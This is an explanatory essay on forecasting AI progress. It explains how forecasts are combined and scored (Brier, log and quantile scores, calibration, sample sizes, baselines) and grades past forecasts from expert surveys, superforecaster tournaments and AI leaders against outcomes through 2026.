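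Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect the pace of AI to change growth much by 2030. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

The method may understate disagreement about AI. It treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so a dispute over which of those two will happen counts as a dispute about economics. This grouping probably accounts for only about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points, judging by the spread of the economists' probabilities and the 0.6-point gap between their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios. Karger and colleagues add that people may have interpreted "rapid" differently, although the written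 explanations suggest this wasn't common. They also dropped 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent with each other.

Charts that show only best guesses can make a consensus look firmer than it is. The middle half of the economists put growth between 2% and 3%, but their median low and high figures, meant to leave a 10% chance on either side, were 1% and 4%. Averaging the economists' whole distributions gives a wider range still, from 0.7% to 4.6%. Karger and colleagues use the medians for their main forecasts, citing evidence that medians may be more accurate, and use the averaged distributions to study disagreement. Averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a forecast that is no longer well calibrated.

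### What a headline should report

Writers who cite a combined figure often leave out how it was calculated. Sarma and colleagues and Karger and colleagues both describe ESPAI's 2047 figure as a median, which a reader could easily take for the middle respondent's answer rather than a point on an average curve.

A responsible headline figure comes with the spread of answers, the wording of the question, the sample and the combining rule. For ESPAI's 2023 round, that could be done in a short paragraph:

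AI Impacts contacted 18,459 authors of AI papers, and 15% responded. On average, those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. When the question was about automating all occupations, the average reached 50% only after 2100. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time until respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task.

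This still leaves out how far apart the respondents were. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. An editor with room for only one more sentence after the date should probably use it to report that spread.

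## How forecasts are scored for calibration and accuracy

After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because forecasters who know it can adjust their answers to it. Some rules reward exaggeration, while others give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

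Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let q be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − y)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version gives twice these values, so published scores aren't always on the same scale.)

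The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The same 70% forecast gets 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.69, and there is no limit to how bad a score can get. Some writers leave out the minus sign, which makes higher scores better.

The Brier and log scores can disagree about who did better when a question has more than two outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave Brazil a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better log score because they gave the actual result a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score because the second put 45% on a single wrong outcome, the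 draw. MacKay finds this unfair, and the forecasting tournaments in his mathematics department at York now use the log score.

### Why honest answers get the best expected score

Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. The forecaster expects a Brier score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

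Adding and subtracting p² gives the version in Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first part. The second part is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability, p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The log score is also proper. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

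Some rules that seem reasonable fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting the forecasts that fall on the right side of 50% isn't much better. As *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out, nothing else about the forecast then matters, so an answer of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

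Specialists can also misjudge whether a score is proper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. It is easier to read than the Brier score because a perfect forecaster gets 100% and someone who always answers 50% gets 50%. They also wrote that the index was proper, because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader replied that on a single question the index is just one minus the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index isn't proper and published a correction, adding that the mistake doesn't affect the ranking on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters.

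A proper rule also no longer rewards honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. A forecaster in third place near the end has a reason to gamble on extreme answers, and the leader has a reason to play safe. MacKay played safe while leading his department's first tournament. His cautious forecasts turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the person in second place had been submitting all along. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

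### Calibration and discrimination in ten forecasts

An average Brier score mixes several things. To separate them, an analyst puts all the questions with the same forecast into one group and compares that forecast with how often the events in the group happened:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's forecast and its observed frequency, averaged over all questions.
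- Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way.
- Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Uncertainty is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ben answers 50% every time. The other three pick the same five events as likely and the same five as unlikely. Four of the likely events and one of the unlikely ones happen.

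| Forecaster | Likely / unlikely events | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Carla | 90% / 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Dev | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Eva | 100% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | infinite |

Carla's forecast for each group is 10 points from the observed frequency, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. The observed frequencies of 80% and 20% are each 30 points from the overall 50%, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. Her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. The average of her ten squared errors is also 0.17, since eight are 0.01 and two are 0.81, for a total of 1.70.

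Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless, like those of the forecaster who says 30% every morning. Eva is badly overconfident, but her forecasts contain more information than Ben's and get a better Brier score. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) criticises the habit of judging betting markets by calibration alone.

Judging forecasters only by calibration can favour the less useful one. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners, or 20%, becomes pope, so the 10% forecasts look miscalibrated. But the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

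Small samples make the split unreliable. If Carla's 90% forecasts were exactly right, at least one of the five events would still fail to happen 41% of the time, so her record is weak evidence of overconfidence. The split also depends on how forecasts are grouped. If a forecaster gives ten different probabilities for ten events, each group contains one event with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%, and the formula gives the maximum possible discrimination whatever the forecasts were. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, such as all those from 60% to 80%. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, statisticians agree on what the three parts mean but have argued for half a century about how to calculate them.

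### How the rules treat a surprise

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the XPT's superforecasters had given 2.3% and its experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last row adds an invented forecaster who was surer still:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
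| 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

All three get similarly bad Brier scores, because the Brier score can't go above 1. The log score keeps growing as the forecast approaches zero, and the gap between two forecasters' log scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their log scores differ by ln 3.7, or about 1.3, as the table shows.

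The scoring rules differ less over a long series of similar questions. Each time the event doesn't happen, someone who always forecasts 2.3% scores slightly better than someone who always forecasts 8.6%. Overall, the lower forecast scores better under the Brier score if fewer than about one in 18 of the events happen, and under the log score if fewer than about one in 21 do. One gold medal is therefore not enough to show which habit is better.

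A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which later successes cannot offset. The organisers of an American influenza forecasting contest avoided this by capping the penalty at 10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the capped score is no longer proper. MacKay thinks the infinite penalty is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

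For rare disasters, the log score seems better than the Brier score. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0.01% is too low by a factor of 100 but worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. Few scored records contain enough questions to detect a difference that small. Paleka and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both scores along with calibration.

### Scoring quantities and dates

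Many forecasts give a range. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 quantities, about 16 of them should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting, follows the standard practice of calling a forecaster overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above. Forecasters can easily cheat this measure. For example, someone could get exactly 80% by giving 16 intervals from zero to infinity and four so narrow that they miss.

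Quantile loss (also called pinball loss) is harder to cheat because it depends on how far the outcome is from the forecast. A quantile is a point on the forecaster's curve, such as the year by which a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving. If the stated probability is τ (here 0.1), the loss is 1 − τ for every year the milestone arrives before the quantile, or τ for every year it arrives after. The penalty per year is therefore nine times as large for an early arrival as for a late one, which is reasonable because the forecaster said a late arrival was nine times as likely.

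This rule also rewards honesty. Let F be the forecaster's real probability that the event comes before the stated year. Moving that year slightly later adds (1 − τ) × F to the expected loss and subtracts τ × (1 − F). These amounts are equal when F = τ, so the best answer for the 10% point is the year by which the forecaster believes the event has a 10% chance of happening.

Suppose two people forecast when a milestone will arrive:

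| 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Total loss if it arrives in 2027 | Total loss if it arrives in 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 2032 | 2050 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 12.5 | 5.5 |

The 12.5 is the sum of 0.9 × 3 years for the 10% point, 0.5 × 13 for the median and 0.1 × 33 for the 90% point. An interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the interval from 2026 to 2050 scores 24, its width, and the interval from 2030 to 2060 scores 30 + 10 × 3 = 60.

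Two scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently if only one of them accounts for distance from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and fairly spread out, the other centred on 80 and narrower. The true count is 190, far above both. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread left more probability for 190. The second does better on a weighted average of interval scores because it was closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation.

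None of these formulas can score a forecast date for a milestone that hasn't happened yet. An analyst has to use the Brier or log score on the forecast probability that it would have happened by now.

### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, and only 70% of them happen. If 80% were the right probability, the share that happened would vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n, where n is the number of independent events. The 10-point gap equals two standard errors when 0.4/√n is 0.05, which happens when n is 64.

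Even 64 questions would reveal the overconfidence only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to land above 70% as below it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 140 questions. These counts include only questions on which the forecaster gave 80%, so someone who uses the whole scale needs many more in total.

Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions, because errors in their probabilities affect the score so little. By the formula above, an error of 10 points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. MacKay calculates that, when events are really 50–50, a forecaster who is always 10 points off still has a 16% chance of beating one who gives the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. His rule of thumb is that a lead of 0.02 over 100 questions is convincing if the two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points. MacKay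 won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which had 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

Luck has more influence on who wins in large tournaments. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so had nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to make errors that improved their scores. The simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous acknowledges is unrealistic, and the effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single first-place finish as evidence of accuracy.

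*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus' scale. This result is inconclusive, because if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

All these calculations assume independent questions, but questions about AI are correlated. For example, one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science within months. The formula for correlated forecasters in the discussion of shared errors also applies to correlated questions. If the surprises on 64 questions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind can never raise that equivalent number above ten, so a fair test needs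 questions from different years and subjects.

Election scores can also be hard to interpret, because a national swing can affect many races at once. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's superforecasters with prices on Polymarket, a betting market, the day before the vote. Over 16 races, the superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. (Alaska was still counting votes, but the superforecasters would lead whichever way it went.) Their whole lead came from five races: Iowa, South Carolina, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In each, they gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. They may have judged five races well, or made one correct guess about a national swing that was counted five times in the score. Good Judgment also sells these forecasts, so it has an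 interest in the result.

Repeated forecasts on one question add even less. In *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, Karvetski compares the same two sources on 1,756 daily forecasts of central bank decisions. The forecasts cover only 25 meetings, so there are at most 25 independent outcomes. Karvetski rightly also reports a result that counts each meeting once.

### Baselines and question difficulty

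A Brier score of 0.09 can reflect excellent forecasting or no skill at all, depending on how often the predicted event happens. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day will average 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day will get 0.25. Analysts therefore often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline score. In the drier place, a forecaster who gets 0.06 has a skill score of 1 − 0.06/0.09, or 33%, relative to the constant 10% forecast. MacKay warns that skill scores still don't allow a fair comparison between tournaments with different questions.

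For quantities, two common baselines are no change and trend extrapolation. A forecaster who can't beat them adds nothing to a simple calculation. If AI systems solved 30% of a benchmark's problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025, the no-change forecast for 2026 is 50% and the straight-line trend forecast is 70%. An analyst can put a range around each, based on how far such forecasts have missed in the past.

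Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either of these baselines on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts did much better than the individuals. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend. The institute says the baselines did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would presumably do much worse on AI benchmarks alone.

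A trend also depends on the scale and period the analyst chooses. When the institute replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index, its straight-line estimate of when AI would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although the data were identical. Anyone who uses a trend as a baseline should choose both before seeing the outcome, because afterward it is easy to find a trend that would have predicted it.

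A forecaster on an open website can also get a good Brier score by answering only easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting the average score on each question from a forecaster's score and dividing by the standard deviation for that question. ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, according to Epoch AI. These corrections depend on who else answered, so a good answer will look average on a question that attracts only strong forecasters.

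Averaging over easy and hard questions can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which of the rare events will happen, but can't do better than 50% on the rest, scores 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the average score on the other half from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.10. The first forecaster would still be more useful to a reader who cares mostly about rare events.

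### Missing, withdrawn and disputed questions

Scoring every question that has resolved so far favours people who expected fast change, as does counting only the milestones that have been reached. "Will this happen by 2036?" can resolve as a yes at any time, but as a no only in 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early in this way. The remedy is to score only questions whose deadline has passed, but this leaves mostly short-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out this limitation in ForecastBench.

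Organisers sometimes withdraw a question because its wording was unclear or its data source disappeared. This doesn't bias the scores if the reason is unrelated to the answer. But if a benchmark's owners stop updating it because AI systems now solve nearly every problem in it, withdrawing the question would remove a case of fast progress from the record and make everyone who had expected slow progress look more accurate than they were.

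Some questions are resolved incorrectly. Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets in ways that traders disputed, and Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolves the questions. A single error can carry a large penalty. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 99% chance but the question is resolved the wrong way, they get a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. Scores depend on the official resolution rather than on what happened, so if 2% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by saying 98%. When a resolution is disputed, the organisers can publish the scores under both answers, as Good Judgment did for Alaska.

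### Hit rates without probabilities

Many published predictions don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them a year later. They counted 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

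This track record is more than most commentators offer. The predictions are dated, the authors say they never edit the wording afterwards, and the misses are counted. The record is good evidence that the authors can name events with a fair chance of happening within a year. A reader who treated their predictions as near-certain would have been wrong about half the time.

A hit rate of 48% doesn't show whether the forecasters were calibrated or how hard their predictions were. If they gave each prediction a 50% chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated, but if they were 80% sure, they were badly overconfident. They say that most of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that they could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. That is a fair point, but nobody recorded how unlikely the events seemed at the time.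 If an independent panel had given the events an average chance of 25%, the expected number of hits would be about 17 and the actual 33 would be very impressive, whereas at an average of 50%, 33 would be ordinary.

The forecasters grade their own predictions, and partial hits leave them a lot of room for judgment. In the latest round, they counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much credit each partial hit gets. They advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion, and they publish a reason for every verdict, which lets others regrade the predictions.

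Grading a forecast only as a hit or miss also discards information about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this as a miss, though it happened later. A forecaster who had given a 40% chance of it happening within one year and 80% within three would have earned some credit for expecting it soon.

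An analysis of the 59 predictions made up to 2024 gave half credit for partial hits. Predictions about industry scored highest (75%), and those about geopolitics and investment scored lowest (38% each). The forecasters conclude that they are better at predicting what AI companies will build than what dealmakers and governments will do. This may be true, but they made only ten predictions about industry and four in each of the other two groups. If one geopolitics miss had been a hit, the score for that group would have been 63% instead of 38%.

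## How AI forecasts by researchers and superforecasters turned out

The first ESPAI round was more than ten years ago, so the dates in many of its shorter-range forecasts have passed. Besides HLMI, the researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and proving publishable theorems. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded labs could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to.

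### Milestones from the first researcher survey

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, found that AI had publicly reached ten of the survey's 32 milestones by February 2023. He used the fixed-probabilities answers and allowed a year for a lab to do the work, so he counted a milestone as due if its median 50% date fell within 5.5 years of the survey. AI had reached four of the eight milestones that were due, and six others ahead of their 50% dates. The remaining 18 were neither due nor reached.

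Here are nine of the milestones, with the 50% dates from Grace and colleagues. These dates combine both wordings, so they differ slightly from the ones Levermore used.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | By February 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Reached |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached |
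| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not reached |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Reached |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | Reached |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Reached |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Reached |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Reached |

AI was ahead of the forecasts in language and programming, and behind them in games and robotics. Some of the delay in games may be due to a lack of interest, since leading labs had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Levermore acknowledges that his grades are partly subjective because a milestone can be feasible without anyone having reached it, and he puts the true number of milestones reached between 7 and 15.

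He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' median answers (0.19 in another version of his post) and concluded that they had done fairly well. Their answers implied that about nine milestones would have arrived, and ten had. The score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (about 0.27) or closer by the same factor (0.29). As of early 2023, the researchers seemed to have judged the overall speed of progress about right.

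Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.216, only slightly worse than the researchers' 0.21. The researchers' opinions about which milestones would come first therefore barely improved their score.

The researchers had some idea which milestones would arrive sooner. Levermore reassigned their forecasts to the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, much worse than their actual 0.21. That shuffle was unlucky, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still clearly worse than 0.21. The researchers lost this advantage by giving low probabilities to too many things that happened. Levermore's method puts 24 milestones at 10%, and six of those, or 25%, had arrived. The method rounds most forecasts down, which is a bit unfair to the researchers, but drawing straight lines between their stated points instead gives nearly the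 same score, 0.22.

Levermore's grades are now almost four years old. Of the 18 milestones that were neither due nor reached at the time, 14 had passed their 50% dates by the summer of 2026 and need grading again. The other four have 50% dates in 2036 or later, and two of them are in mathematics.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest known errors in ESPAI are in its mathematics forecasts. In 2016, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by 2050, and of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by 2059. By 2023, the date for publishable theorems had moved earlier, to 2045, and Grace and colleagues reported 2050 for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In the December 2024 round, the median for the open problem was about 2054.

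OpenAI released a solution to Navier-Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. Systems that can do this could presumably match the best Putnam entrants too. The theorem milestone is slightly less clear, because it also required AI to come up with the theorems, but AI seems to have reached it or come very close.

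The median dates were therefore wrong by 19 to 33 years, but they make the researchers look worse than their full answers do. In 2016, respondents asked for the year by which AI would have a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems gave a median answer of ten years, or 2026. The Putnam forecast was worse, because the median answer put even a 10% chance 15 years away, in 2031.

The 2024 forecast is harder to excuse because its respondents had seen eight more years of progress than the first group and answered less than two years before the event. Even so, their median forecast was four years later than the 2023 median. The two medians may have been calculated slightly differently, so the four-year difference could mean nothing, but there is no sign that the researchers expected a solution soon.

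### Why a revised date is not a score

HLMI hasn't arrived, so no one can score the forecasts of it yet. The forecast date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which shows that the 2023 respondents believed something different. Commentators often treat the change as an admission that the earlier date was wrong, but if HLMI arrives in 2070, for example, the revision will have made the forecast worse.

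Sensible forecasters can revise a forecast without having made a mistake. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise this to 40% or lower it to 20%. If it rises to 40%, 30% was still the right forecast given the evidence at the time. But forecasters who expect their figure to rise on average should raise it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that they are reacting too slowly to the news.

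The HLMI forecasts up to 2023 show no such run. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people who took part in both surveys. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group that shift could be due to chance. In the main surveys, the date barely changed until 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Between the 2016 and 2023 forecasts, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved earlier while their 10% date moved later. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, the 2022 forecast by 2029 and the 2023 forecast by 2027. HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, as a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance should have expected, and this is almost no evidence about whether it will arrive by 2047 or 2060.

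### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The XPT allows a comparison that ESPAI doesn't, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; QuALITY, a test of reading long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

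| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI beat expectations on all four, and the experts gave each outcome at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, so it would be wrong to multiply the ratios, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. Participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, and anyone who underestimated what larger language models could do would have got all four wrong, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four.

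Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, or 60 times the actual amount.

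The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate about AI, which moved fast, and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were generally enthusiastic about technology in their own fields, and not only because they knew more about language models. Four questions on AI and two on climate are far too few to separate these explanations.

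Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, a much larger difference than the one between groups. But it didn't demonstrably beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

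### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP began in 2025, when AI models already scored near the maximum on most of the XPT's benchmarks, so its organisers chose harder ones. Actual results passed several of the panel's forecasts within months. In the table below, FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark. The METR figure is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time.

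| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most of the panel) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
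| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming forecast is the most striking, because AI reached the level expected for 2030 almost at once. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. (Todd gives an even higher figure, 53% by the end of the year, perhaps for a different set of problems.)

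A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. The experts' 14% therefore amounted to about two problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. AI as a whole therefore went from three to five, a less dramatic jump than the best single model's rise from one to five. The objection is fair about the size of the advance, but the forecast was still too low, since the question was about the best single model and the resolution can't now be lower than 33%.

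The experts' median forecast for the time-horizon record was only about 10% above the figure that METR published on 8 May, before the survey had ended and with eight months of the forecast period left. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

By then the panel had become more bullish. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters moved further, and their most common choice rose from the level below, "technology of the decade", to "technology of the century". Their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. In the XPT, the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts on every AI benchmark that has since resolved.

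The table above is not a fair sample of LEAP's questions. Four of its five rows have deadlines that haven't passed, and until they do, a forecast can be shown to be too slow but not too fast. On the work-task question, whose deadline has passed, the forecasters were only slightly low.

### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd compared the forecasting records of superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb was that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

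He reports that three of his formal LEAP forecasts fell within his stated intervals and that the two that missed were much too slow. His median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is an important exception to his headline claim that almost everyone underestimated AI.

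The ranking of the groups is less secure than the general finding. Todd chose a handful of the dozens of questions that LEAP has asked. He compares only the median forecasts with outcomes, so a group with a low median and a sensibly wide spread looks as bad as one that was low and certain. His questions are also closely correlated, so they provide fewer separate tests than there are questions.

The company leaders' place in the ranking has the weakest support. It is based on their public statements, usually made without probabilities, rather than on answers to LEAP's questions, and choosing different statements can give a different impression. The XPT, which used a different set of people and questions, supports Todd's finding that superforecasters were slower than experts, but it had no group of company leaders.

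### Dates that came too soon

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades the leaders much lower. Of the 11 prominent predictions it had recorded by September 2026, five had been settled, and one of those, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. It graded the other four as misses: Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

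Five predictions that the site selected for being loud can't establish a hit rate, but they show why Todd and the Ledger disagree. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. Both methods are reasonable, because someone deciding whether to hire programmers next spring needs the date to be right, while someone comparing the leaders with ESPAI may care more about the size of the error. A forecast of six months for something that takes 18 is off by a factor of three. The researchers' median forecast in December 2024 put an event 30 years away when it was less than two years away, which is off by a factor of more than 15.

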